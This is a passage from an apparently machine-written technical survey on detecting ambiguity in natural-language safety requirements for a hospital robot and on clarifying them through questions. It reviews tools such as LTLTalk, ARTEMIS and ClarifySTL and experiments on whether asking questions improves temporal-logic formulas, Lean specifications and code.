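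### Ambiguity in the text and confusion in the model

Samples can also disagree when the text is clear. "Once the fire alarm has sounded, the robot must stay still" has one sensible reading, but if a model leaves out the second "always" in one of five translations, the solver reports two groups. Kiro acknowledges that its groups may reflect either a real ambiguity or a mistake by the model.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's answers differ even when the text is clear. They took 1,304 programming tasks and made four ambiguous versions of each. On the 164 tasks from one of their sources, they had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write five programs for each version and ran the same tests on all of them. The two programs in a pair behaved differently 14 per cent of the time when the task was clear and 28 per cent when it was ambiguous.

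Using several models may reveal readings that one model never produces. But when Yang and colleagues pooled the programs of five models, the disagreement rates were 31 per cent for clear tasks and 36 per cent for ambiguous ones. The programs disagreed more than those from GPT-4 alone, but the disagreement was a weaker sign of ambiguity, probably because the models also differed in skill. Newer models make fewer programming mistakes, which should reduce the disagreement on clear text.

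Nahum, Nayman and colleagues show in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) that a model's confusion can hide an ambiguity or create the appearance of one. Suppose the engineer asks "How fast may the robot go on the ward?" and "on the ward" could mean in the corridor or beside the beds. A model that doesn't know the hospital's limits may guess 0.5 metres per second for both, so its answers agree even though the question is ambiguous. It may also give different guesses for two phrasings of the same meaning, which can make a question look ambiguous when it isn't.

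Their remedy is to have the model list ways to clarify the question without answering it, merge those that mean the same, and estimate how likely each remaining interpretation is. The entropy of those estimates is the ambiguity score. An engineer could adapt this by having the model state the readings in English before it writes any formulas, so that a logical error in a formula isn't mistaken for a new reading.

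The improvement was small. Given one ambiguous and one clear input chosen at random, the new method ranked the ambiguous one higher 63.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60.9 per cent for the best earlier method that relied on answers and 50 per cent for chance. It did so with between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output. The averages for both methods cover three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three sets of questions. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still overlook readings, particularly when telling them apart requires knowledge of the field.

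### Varying what the reader knows

Ten samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, try to imitate readers who know different amounts. In their example, "real-time" data on a server might mean data updated every minute to the person who runs the server, every millisecond to a software engineer, and every day to a manager.

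Their program asks a language model which words in a requirement are doubtful and what question would clarify each one. It looks for the answers in the rest of the requirements document and, if they aren't there, searches three collections of Wikipedia articles. For one test document, on a weather system for roads, the "novice" collection had the 99 articles that matched the document's keywords. The "intermediate" collection added articles from the same categories, bringing the total to 5,385, and the "expert" collection added subcategories, bringing it to 31,774. The program takes three passages from each collection and scores how similar they are. It treats the requirement as clear if three passages, one from each collection, are all similar enough. Otherwise, it flags the requirement.

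Two specialists in transport systems judged that differences in background knowledge made 76 of 288 requirements ambiguous. The program performed best with GPT-4o-mini, one of four fairly small models tested, with an average recall of 0.75 on requirements held back for testing. This figure averages the share of ambiguous requirements it flagged and the share of clear ones it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The specialists had seen GPT-4's interpretations when they labelled the requirements, and Nair and Anish note that this may have influenced them.

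Comparing passages for similarity is a much looser test than using a solver. Two passages that recommend distances of one metre and ten metres would probably score as similar, though they would make a robot behave very differently. The method also missed some ambiguities because the passages were all vague in the same way. It does catch words that repeated sampling may miss, such as "handover", which specialists and outsiders each find clear but understand differently. However, Wikipedia doesn't cover how one particular ward uses the word, and 31,774 loosely related articles don't amount to expertise. Nair and Anish say they meant to capture relative differences in knowledge, not to model real experts.

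The program also suggests clearer wording, but some of its suggestions are wrong. One requirement was that a road-traffic system should calculate "measures of effectiveness". The program's rewrite specified "Daylight Autonomy", a measure of the natural light in a building, with thresholds in lux. Readers would easily spot that mistake, but they might miss a threshold meant for a different kind of robot. Nair and Anish require an analyst to check every suggestion.

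An engineer could combine this idea with a solver. She would give the model the nurses' handbook before some translations and the robot's manual before others, then use the solver to compare the formulas. If the formulas fell into groups that matched the two documents, she would know whose understanding differed and whom to ask.

### Asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous

The simplest method is to ask a model directly. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this, AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 examples labelled by linguists. It treats a sentence as ambiguous when different conclusions follow from its different readings. For example, "slow down for visitors and patients in wheelchairs" requires a robot to slow down for a visitor on foot only if "in wheelchairs" describes just the patients. When GPT-4 had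 to spell out the different meanings, human judges accepted its answers 32 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for those in the collection.

Later models often flag clear requests as ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether programming tasks were ambiguous, only about half of the tasks the models flagged actually were. Each clear task had one ambiguous counterpart of each type, so a model that flagged every task would have done as well. On one set of tasks, Claude 3.5, from 2024, flagged 97 per cent of those with an ambiguous word, but its precision of 50.8 per cent implies that it also flagged about 94 per cent of the clear ones.

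Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable, because the "clear" tasks were the original ones, before the researchers added an ambiguity. De Bruijn and Dekkers's parser found a second structure in nearly every requirement. A model that points out every possible reading does not help an engineer who wants to know which ones people would actually hold. Yang and colleagues also found that the models rarely identified the ambiguous phrase correctly unless they could also explain its meanings.

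A more recent test seems to show much better results. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) asked models to name the types of ambiguities planted in business tasks. GPT-5.1 was right 88 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 92 per cent. But the models were given the number of ambiguities in each task, which was always three, so they never had to decide whether a text was ambiguous, which is where the older models had failed.

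Models may also recognise an ambiguity without acting on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, and found that they could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but rarely asked for clarification on their own. *Trick or Neat* (2025) similarly found that a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones, although the models could not do so reliably in their own answers.

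Stronger models have not closed this gap. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ambiguous requests with no hint that anything was unclear. The models tended to attempt a solution in their first reply and often assumed something the simulated user had not meant. An engineer who pastes the nurses' demand into such a model and asks for a formula should therefore expect one formula, with no mention of other readings. To find those, she has to ask for them explicitly or run the translation several times and compare the results.

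## How rival readings are turned into a question

Once a tool has found rival readings of a demand, somebody has to ask the person who made the demand which one they meant. Showing them the formulas is unlikely to work. *STL* (2023) ran tests that included people with no training in formal methods, and concludes that temporal-logic formulas are not inherently readable and that experts overestimate their readability. Most tools therefore translate the choice into something a lay person can judge. Kiro, for example, hides its formulas and offers two options in English.

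### Three ways to ask about one demand

Suppose the nurses say "slow down when someone is near". The engineer could ask what they mean in three ways.

| Form | Question | What the nurse has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you mean by 'near'?" | Put her meaning into words |
| Choice of paraphrases | "Should the robot slow down when someone is (a) within one metre or (b) within two metres?" | Pick a sentence |
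| Scenario | "A visitor walks beside the robot, a metre and a half away, and it keeps going at full speed. Does that break your rule?" | Say yes or no |

An open question is the best way to uncover a reading that nobody has listed. If the nurse answers "close enough to trip over it", the engineer learns that she is worried about falls as well as collisions. But her answer is also in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate it too. And because "near" is vague, she may not be able to give a number.

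If the question offers a choice of paraphrases, the engineer can use the answer at once. A single question can decide among any number of readings, provided the nurse can tell the paraphrases apart. This is easy with two options, but not with eight long sentences that differ by a word or two.

A scenario is the easiest kind of question for the user to answer, because she only has to judge one event. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, write that users can easily show a robot doing a task but get confused when asked to show how not to do it. With a ready-made scenario, they don't have to give that demonstration. But a yes or no gives little information, so one scenario is seldom enough to identify the intended reading.

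In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tried something close to paraphrases and scenarios on real users. Their tool, FlashProg, writes small programs that extract data from text files, based on a few examples the user highlights. Many programs can fit the same examples, sometimes as many as 10³⁰. In one mode, users browsed English paraphrases of the alternatives and picked the parts they wanted. In the other, the tool ran the most likely programs on the user's own file, found a place where their results differed, and asked which result was right.

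Both modes significantly reduced errors without slowing people down. Participants slightly preferred the questions about examples, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs. Mayer and colleagues think participants preferred this mode because the system asks its questions unprompted, whereas browsing helps only a user who has already noticed a mistake. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people judge examples better than paraphrases. Extracting data is also an easier case than safety, because the user's file contains every line the program has to handle, while a rule for a robot must also cover events that have never happened on the ward.

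### Paraphrases of formulas

Translating a candidate formula into English, so that people can compare it with what they meant, is called back-translation. Here are two candidates for the nurses' demand, where near means that someone is within one metre and slow means that the speed is at most 0.3 metres per second:

A: G (near → slow)

B: G (near → G slow)

A good back-translation of A is "whenever someone is near, the robot goes slowly", and a good one of B is "once someone has been near, the robot goes slowly for the rest of the delivery".

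A language model can write such sentences fluently, but it can also fail to preserve the difference between them. If it rendered both formulas as "the robot must always go slowly once someone is near", the nurse would see the same option twice. It could also render both formulas about supervision, ∃n ∀r sup(n, r) and ∀r ∃n sup(n, r), as "a nurse must supervise every robot", which is the original ambiguous sentence. If the model varied the wording a little, the nurse might choose the version that sounded better, without knowing that the options stood for different requirements.

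A tool can check that each paraphrase matches its original formula by having the model translate the paraphrase back into logic and a solver compare the two formulas, as VERIMED did for the dialysis machine. This check can't detect a paraphrase that the model translates correctly but the nurse misunderstands.

Another safeguard is to write the options in structured English, a restricted language in which each sentence corresponds to exactly one formula. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses one called FRETish. Its sentences are unambiguous, but only to a reader who knows its conventions, which the nurse has never learned. "Upon" refers to the moment when a condition first becomes true, and "whenever" to every time it is true. In everyday speech, "slow down upon meeting a patient" and "slow down whenever you meet a patient" are hard to tell apart.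 A nurse who picked "upon" might get a robot that slows down for the first patient it meets and not for the second.

### How a solver finds a scenario

The tool that Gavran and colleagues built, LTLTalk, asks about scenarios. The user types a command for a simulated robot and demonstrates it once by steering the robot on a screen. The tool then generates several formulas that fit both the words and the demonstration. To choose between the two likeliest, ψ₁ and ψ₂, it has a solver look for a trace that satisfies

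(ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂) ∨ (¬ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂)

In other words, exactly one of the two formulas must accept the trace.

Applied to A and B, the search goes like this. Every trace that B accepts, A accepts too, so the solver can only satisfy A ∧ ¬B. A single state won't do, because a robot that is slow beside somebody satisfies both formulas, and one that is fast beside somebody violates both. Two states are enough:

1. Someone is near, and the robot is slow.
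2. Nobody is near, and the robot is fast.

Reading A accepts this trace and reading B rejects it. The nurse receives the trace as a question: "A visitor stands next to the robot, which is going slowly. When she has gone, it speeds up again. Is that all right?"

LTLTalk puts two more conditions on the trace. It must be physically possible, so the solver also receives the rules of the simulated world, such as the rule that the robot can't pass through walls. In a hospital, a visitor can't vanish within a second, so a realistic trace would be longer than two states. The trace should also be easy to understand, so the solver minimises its length and the number of facts in the opening scene.

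In one of the paper's examples, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)", meaning the tile at those coordinates, and demonstrates it. The tool generates four possible rules: take one red item, take one item of any colour, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking every red item. It shows the robot picking up a green triangle, and the user says no, which removes the rule about any colour. Then it shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user says yes, which removes the two rules that require taking every red item.

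Gavran and colleagues ran the tool five times on each of ten such tasks. Its first guess was right in 15 of the 50 runs. After an average of 2.4 questions per run, it had the right formula in 38. These were all the runs in which the right formula was among the tool's five initial candidates. The experiments compared the results with known target formulas, and the paper reports no trial with human users.

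### From seven questions to three

LTLTalk separates two readings at a time, and each answer is guaranteed to rule out at least one of them, so a user may have to answer n − 1 questions to choose among n readings. ARTEMIS, developed by Mendoza and colleagues, looks for a trace that about half of the remaining readings accept. Either answer then rules out about half of them, so the number of questions grows roughly with log₂ n.

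The nurses' demand is ambiguous in three ways. "Near" may mean within one metre or within two. The robot may have to slow down at once or within two seconds, and it may have to stay slow until the person has gone or for the rest of the delivery. Together, these options give eight possible readings, and three scenarios are enough to tell them all apart.

| Scenario | Four readings accept it | Four readings reject it |
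|---|---|---|
| A visitor walks beside the robot for ten seconds, 1.5 metres away, and it keeps going at full speed | Near means one metre | Near means two metres |
| A visitor steps out of a doorway half a metre away. The robot slows down a second later and stays slow for the rest of the delivery | Slow within two seconds | Slow at once |
| A visitor steps out half a metre away and walks alongside. The robot slows down at once, and speeds up when she has gone | Slow until she has gone | Slow for the rest of the delivery |

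Each answer halves the list, from eight to four, two and one.

A tool that works through pairs might instead begin with a trace in which a visitor stands 1.5 metres away for one second. The robot is slow during that second, fast during the next, and slow from then on. This trace violates only the strictest of the eight readings (two metres, at once, for the rest of the delivery). If the nurse accepts it, seven readings remain. If each of her answers eliminates only one reading, she has to answer seven questions.

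Halving also works when the readings form a scale. Suppose "near" could mean any of eight distances, from half a metre to four metres in half-metre steps. A robot that passes a visitor at full speed, 2.25 metres away, satisfies the demand under the four smaller distances and violates it under the four larger ones.

Asking yes-or-no questions about scenarios fails when the readings exclude one another. If "park by the lift" could refer to any of eight bays, a scenario can show the robot in only one of them, and each "no" rules out only that bay. Finding the right bay may take seven questions, however well the solver chooses them. In this case, the engineer should ask "Which bay?" instead.

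Mendoza and colleagues support the log₂ n figure with a counting argument. If n readings could accept or reject traces in every combination, there would be 2ⁿ combinations. As n grows, nearly all of them are close to an even split, just as nearly all long series of coin tosses have about as many heads as tails. So when n is large, for nearly all possible sets of readings, the solver can find a trace that removes almost half. But the readings of one sentence are not a random set, and they often overlap or exclude each other, so the experiments are better evidence than this argument. The paper's illustration also slightly overstates the method's efficiency. It reaches one of nine readings in three questions, but three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight readings, so at least one of the nine must take a fourth question.

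### Asking about one phrase at a time

A trace for a long rule can involve many variables, and the user has to keep them all in mind. ARTEMIS avoids this by breaking the sentence up. One of its test cases, from the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, requires that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" while the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. ARTEMIS handles it in four steps:

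1. A language model splits the sentence into phrases and proposes several FRETish versions of each. Here it offered two versions of "exceeding sensor limits" and nine of the phrase about the pullup, which leaves open when the pullup starts and how long it lasts.
2. The user checks that the phrases together contain everything in the original sentence and nothing else.
3. For each version of a phrase, the tool looks up a small formula that captures behaviour common to every full rule containing that version.
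4. The user judges traces for these small formulas, one phrase at a time.

When the user's verdict conflicts with a small formula, the tool can discard every full rule that contains that formula. A trace for the pullup phrase shows whether the pullup is on or off at each moment and leaves out sensors, failures and the pilot.

If a sentence has N phrases with K versions each, there are up to Kᴺ full rules, but it takes only about N × log₂ K questions to choose among them. For example, three phrases with four versions each make 64 rules and need six questions. Comparing the 64 rules two at a time could take 63 questions.

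### How well ARTEMIS did

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements, including 121 for a medical ventilator. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, produce ten formulas for each requirement, and counted a success if at least one matched a formula that experts considered plausible. By this measure, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best earlier method when using Gemini and 1.43 times as accurate when using GPT-4.1. The gap was wider for complicated requirements. On the harder requirements for robots that work with people in the nuclear industry, ARTEMIS succeeded 38 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, while the earlier methods never succeeded.

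To compare the effort, they gave ARTEMIS and LTLTalk the same lists of candidate formulas.

| | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces needed for one requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average length of a trace, in steps | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Average time to generate traces | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest time to generate traces | 4.6 minutes | 41 minutes |

For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer traces on average. Its traces were slightly longer but had fewer variables, a little over three on average. The longest wait for a question was 41 minutes, which would be a problem in an interview with a nurse.

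A program answered all of these questions in place of a human user, by checking each trace against an expert's formula. The three experts who took part listed the plausible readings of each requirement, and they found up to 64 for a single sentence about the ventilator. Mendoza and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking the phrases in step 2, which they treated as negligible.

In the simulation, a right answer was always available because the researchers added the experts' formulas to every list. On its own, ARTEMIS with Gemini produced no plausible formula for 14 per cent of the requirements, even after 1,000 attempts. For those requirements, a real user such as a nurse would have had only wrong readings to choose from.

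People also make mistakes, unlike a program that looks up its answers. Each wrong answer eliminates the user's intended reading, because the tool keeps only the formulas that agree with all her answers. If a nurse misjudges one scenario in 20, and her mistakes are independent, she has an 86 per cent chance of answering three questions without an error, 70 per cent for seven questions, and 57 per cent for eleven. Asking fewer questions therefore makes the result more reliable and saves her time. To catch mistakes, a tool could also repeat an early question in a different form before settling on a formula.

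### Options that steer the answer

A nurse who has to choose between one metre and two will probably assume that a sensible distance is close to those figures. But the figures may be a language model's guesses. If the model had offered three metres and five, she might have chosen three just as confidently. People's judgements about rules do depend on how researchers question them, as Struchiner and colleagues found when they added a question about blame.

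The engineer can reduce this influence by asking the open question first and showing the options afterwards. A nurse who has already said "close enough to trip over it" can compare the options with her own answer. The engineer can also vary the order of the options between nurses and check whether they choose an option more often when it is listed first.

Offering two options also suggests that one of them must be right. Suppose the nurse thinks that whether the person has seen the robot matters, and distance doesn't. A patient facing away needs more warning than a porter watching the robot approach. If the form has a "neither" button with room for a comment, she can say so, and the engineer discovers that the world model needs a variable for where people are looking. Otherwise she will pick the less bad option, and the record will show that she approved it.

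*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) describes a tool, SynthTL, that does offer this option. SynthTL shows an expert several translations of each fragment of a specification and asks for a better one if the expert rejects them all. In a test on part of a standard for connecting the components of a chip, the expert checked 96 fragments and had to correct 18 formulas and 11 ways of splitting up the text. A tool that only let the expert choose from its own list could not have reached the right specification. However, SynthTL's experts can write the missing formula themselves, whereas a nurse would have to explain in words what was wrong, and the engineer would have to generate new readings from her explanation.

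The nurse may also think either option would do. Speakers don't always have one reading in mind, and making them choose can create a requirement nobody had. With an "I don't mind" button, the engineer can pick whichever rule is easier to verify, and she knows which parts of the rule she can change later without going back to the ward.

### What a yes or no leaves out

In the second scenario in the table, the robot slows down a second late and then crawls for the rest of the delivery. A nurse might reject this scenario because the crawling makes the medicine late, even though the one-second delay doesn't bother her. The tool would wrongly treat her answer as a demand that the robot slow down at once, and delete all four readings that allow a short delay, including the one she meant.

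Rewriting the scenario solves this problem. If the visitor walks beside the robot until it arrives, the robot has a good reason to stay slow throughout, and the nurse can object only to the late start. More generally, the question should be "Does this break your safety rule?" rather than "Is this all right?", because a robot can obey a safety rule and still be useless. It also helps to ask the nurse what was wrong whenever she rejects a scenario, since a bare "no" leaves out the most informative part of what she knows.

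Short scenarios reduce the risk of such misunderstandings, but they also leave out facts she may need. In "Someone is within a metre, and the robot is going fast", the person could be a surgeon or a toddler. Each nurse will imagine the missing details herself, so two who give different answers may have judged different scenes. An engineer could take the scenes from the robot's log or from incidents the nurses remember, much as FlashProg takes its questions from the user's own file. The nurses would recognise such scenes, though the log may contain none that distinguishes between two particular readings.

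Even a correct answer covers only the scenario that the nurse saw. In one LTLTalk task, the robot had to "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)". The right formula was longer than the default settings allowed, so the tool asked an average of three questions that could not lead to it. When Gavran and colleagues raised the limit, the tool chose a rule that the robot must visit the first place *before* the second. That rule fitted the user's only demonstration, but the command did not specify an order. The tool found the right formula once it had a second demonstration. Similarly, a nurse who shows a hospital robot the way to ward 3 and then to ward 5 could end up with a robot that is not allowed to go to ward 5 first.

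The three scenarios for "near" carry a similar risk. Suppose the nurse accepts the first, in which the robot passes a visitor at full speed, 1.5 metres away. The tool then keeps only the readings with a limit of one metre, which also allow full speed past a frail patient at 1.01 metres. The nurse has never seen that case and might well object to it. Before adopting the last remaining formula, the engineer should read its paraphrase to the nurse and show her a few of the most worrying cases it permits.

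## Whether asking improves the resulting rule

Answering questions takes up the nurses' time, so an engineer will want to know whether it improves the formula. The direct test is to translate the same demand with and without questions and compare both formulas with a correct one. Researchers have run versions of this test on temporal logic, program specifications and ordinary code. Questions often improved the result, but in several set-ups they made it worse.

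### ClarifySTL's loop

ClarifySTL translates requirements into signal temporal logic in two stages. The first looks for missing information, which *ClarifySTL* calls "vagueness". A requirement may lack a time ("soon"), a number ("the speed is high") or a logical link, as in "speed above 50, brake activates", which leaves out the "if". The second stage looks for ambiguity, such as a pronoun that could refer to either of two signals. Both stages run the same loop:

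1. A detector decides whether the requirement has a fault of this kind.
2. If it does, a language model writes a question about the fault.
3. The user answers.
4. A language model rewrites the requirement to include the answer.
5. The detector reads the new version, and the stage ends when it finds nothing more.

Only then does a model translate the sentence into a formula.

The detectors use a small language model with 8 billion parameters. To train and test them, the researchers had GPT-4o introduce faults into clear requirements, for example by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high". On examples held back for testing, the detectors were right about missing information 91 per cent of the time and about ambiguity 93 per cent of the time, compared with 63 and 55 per cent for GPT-4o. They did about as well on faulty requirements from two older benchmarks, which suggests they hadn't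 just learned to recognise the kinds of faults GPT-4o introduces.

### A worked example that goes wrong

The paper follows one requirement through the whole loop. If signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The first stage asks, "What specific value should signal x₂ decrease?", and the user answers 0.5. The second stage asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user says the first time. The clarified sentence says that x₂ will "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds, starting from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The tool then produces this formula:

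F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

The formula does not mean the same thing as the sentence. The numbers in square brackets limit an operator to a period, counted from the moment at which the formula applies. Here that moment is time 0 for both periods. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the sentence applies to seconds 100 to 130, but the formula restricts x₂ during seconds 0 to 30.

Suppose a hospital robot had a rule of this form, with an alarm in place of x₁ and its speed in place of x₂. The robot would comply if it started its delivery slowly and then drove at full speed past the alarm, but it would break the rule if it started fast and slowed down as soon as the alarm sounded.

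Putting the second operator inside the first, as in G[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30] …), would start the 30 seconds when x₁ is above 0.2, as intended. But it would do so every time x₁ is above 0.2, so limiting it to the first time would take a longer formula.

The formula also misuses the number. A signal that drops from 3.0 to 2.5 has decreased by 0.5, but it violates x₂ < 0.5. A signal that stays at 0.4 satisfies the formula without decreasing. The question probably caused this error, because a user who replies "0.5" could mean a drop *by* 0.5 or a drop *to* 0.5. The detector still passed the rewritten sentence as clear.

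The timing error arose after the last question. ClarifySTL checks each new version of the sentence but never shows the user a trace that the final formula accepts or rejects. Showing the user one scenario with a late alarm would have exposed the mistake.

### What the gains measure

On two benchmarks, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn, ClarifySTL beat KGST, the best earlier translator, which asks no questions. The gains were 12.9 to 14.3 percentage points according to the results table, but 12.1 to 13.9 according to the abstract. These figures measure how many symbols match the reference formula, position by position, rather than how many formulas are correct, so a formula can score well even if one mistake makes it wrong.

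A second measure, closer to what an engineer needs, is how often the tool's formula and the reference give the same verdict on traces the researchers generated. ClarifySTL's formulas agreed with the reference on 82.7 per cent of traces for DeepSTL and 84.9 per cent for STL-DivEn, so they still gave a different verdict on about one trace in six. KGST's formulas agreed on 70.3 and 73.6 per cent.

ClarifySTL and KGST differ in more than their questions. The paper also reports tests of five general models with and without questions. In these tests, one prompt covered the whole process in place of the trained detectors. The table shows the percentage of traces on which each model's formulas agreed with the reference.

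| Model | DeepSTL, no questions | DeepSTL, with questions | STL-DivEn, no questions | STL-DivEn, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 52.3 | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 | 58.1 | 72.4 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.4 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 69.5 |

The paper concludes that interactive methods do better than direct translation. That holds for all five models on DeepSTL but for none of them on STL-DivEn. A likely reason for the STL-DivEn result is that these models are poor at telling faulty requirements from clear ones, so they ask needless questions and then rewrite sentences that were fine.

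Tests of ClarifySTL with one of its two stages switched off give better evidence that the questions themselves help. Removing either stage lowered its symbol score on DeepSTL from 67 to about 54 per cent. That is only one or two points above KGST, so either stage alone seems to add very little, which is odd because each is supposed to remove its own kind of fault.

### Who answered ClarifySTL's questions

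Ten people answered the questions, all of them graduate students or researchers with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic. Each faulty requirement went to three of them. Depending on the benchmark and the kind of fault, 91.5 to 98.4 per cent of the final formulas were judged correct. When two participants clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87.2 per cent of the time.

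These specialists had not written the requirements, most of which had no human author because they came from templates and language models. Their agreement shows that specialists fill gaps in similar ways, but not that they filled them as an author would have wanted.

Three more graduate students, with at least two years' experience of writing such formulas, rated the questions. When GPT-4o wrote the questions, the students judged that about 93 per cent of those on missing information and 95 per cent of those on ambiguity addressed the right fault, and that about 90 per cent were clear. A question about when a time window starts may confuse a nurse even if these students find it clear.

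The paper's "non-expert users" were three computer science students with some training in the logic. They looked for faults and wrote questions but did not answer any. They spotted missing information 79 per cent of the time and ambiguity 72 per cent of the time, which was worse than the trained detectors but better than every general model in the comparison.

### Questions before a specification in Lean

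Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Eliciting Specifications*, using 189 tasks that require a specification in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which sets the requirements its output must meet. For a program that unlocks the robot's drawers, the precondition might be that the patient has a prescription, and the postcondition that her drawer opens and no other does.

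In the baseline, a model wrote the specification directly from the task description. In the other condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked up to three or up to ten questions, which another copy of Sonnet 4.6 answered as the developer. The first copy then wrote a fuller description, and the baseline model turned it into Lean. A specification passed only if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and checks against the reference found it neither too strict nor too loose.

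| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Change in points (95% interval) | Up to 10 questions | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | −2.6 (−10.1 to +4.8) | 56.1% | −4.2 (−12.2 to +3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) | 65.6% | +6.3 (0.0 to +12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | +4.8 (−0.5 to +10.1) | 64.6% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.6) |
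| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | +0.5 (−5.8 to +6.9) | 60.3% | −3.2 (−10.6 to +4.2) |

Asking lowered the score when Sonnet 4.6 did every step. The best combination, with GPT-5.6 writing the Lean, gained 6.3 points, or 12 tasks. The losses are no more certain than the gains, and even this largest gain is uncertain. Its interval extends to zero, an exact test gives p-values of 0.065 and 0.073, and it is the best of eight results, which makes it more likely to be due to chance.

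The totals also don't show how many specifications changed in each direction. With GPT-5.6 and up to three questions, 24 went from failing to passing and 12 went from passing to failing, so an engineer who adopts the questions would fix some rules and break others.

The study can't show that GPT-5.6 makes better use of answers than Sonnet 4.6 does, because each combination had its own dialogues. It also had no control in which a model asked a fixed list of questions, so it doesn't establish that the models' own questions were well chosen.

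### How a clearer description can give a worse formula

A fuller description gives a model more clauses to translate, and it can get any of them wrong. If the model translates each clause correctly 98 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets a five-clause description entirely right about 90 per cent of the time and a fifteen-clause one about 74 per cent of the time.

Something like this seems to have happened to Sonnet 4.6. Without questions, 162 of its 189 specifications compiled, compared with only 147 when it could ask up to three. Most of the drop was in the postconditions, which usually have to specify more than the preconditions. Among the specifications that compiled, the share that passed rose from 70 to 74 per cent, which fits the idea that the answers were useful but were lost in the translation. This is weak evidence because the two percentages cover different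 sets of tasks.

A model may also replace an exact rule with several looser ones. In one task, the specification first required the output to equal an exact filtering of the input list, and it passed. After the questions, it required the output to contain certain items and to be a sublist of the input, and it failed. Such rules can accept an output that lists an item once when the input contains it twice.

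Some of the gains were real corrections. In a task about averaging two whole numbers, the first specification allowed a range of answers, so it accepted 1 as the average of 1 and 0. After the questions, the specification required exact integer division, which gives 0.

Some gains had nothing to do with meaning. One task asked for the longest sequence of characters that two lists both start with. The original specification had no known error, but the checker could not settle six of its sixteen tests, and any unsettled test counts as a failure. The model then asked, "How many conjuncts should the postcondition have, and what is each one?" The simulated developer listed all five, and the new version passed every test. Allaham and colleagues count this as a gain in what the checker can certify, not as a repair.

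### What unclear instructions cost coding agents

Studies of code have the advantage that tests can show whether a program does what its author wanted. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model does when it works from a flawed task description without asking about it. They had GPT-4 write incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of over 1,100 short Python tasks, which five researchers reviewed. On the 164 tasks from one source, GPT-4 solved 73.8 per cent of the originals but only 45.1 per cent of the incomplete versions, 34.8 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 6.7 per cent of the contradictory ones.

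This was hard to notice because, for the ambiguous tasks, 99 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran without an error. About two-thirds of all its programs ran but produced wrong results.

Some of these failures are unavoidable. The tests accept only the original meaning, so a program that implements another valid reading counts as wrong, and no program can satisfy contradictory instructions. Some rewrites were also more like riddles than careless requests, such as "three-sided form stretched across a distance" for a triangular prism. The models are also old.

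In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the performance lost to missing details can be recovered through answers to a model's questions. They had GPT-4o cut important details from 500 real bug reports, then compared three conditions: the full report, the shortened report, and the shortened report with a simulated user who had the full version and could answer questions. Answers significantly improved the results of all six models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1, a weaker model, reached 54 per cent. The instructions in this experiment required the models to ask questions, so the gains show how much answers help a model that has been told to ask.

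In a second experiment, the models got either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask. With a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 per cent of the shortened reports. When the instructions stressed that success depended on asking, that fell to 18 per cent, and it asked needlessly about 3 per cent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. Llama 3.1, when strongly encouraged to ask, did so for nearly every report, including 93 per cent of the full ones.

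### Whether models ask unprompted

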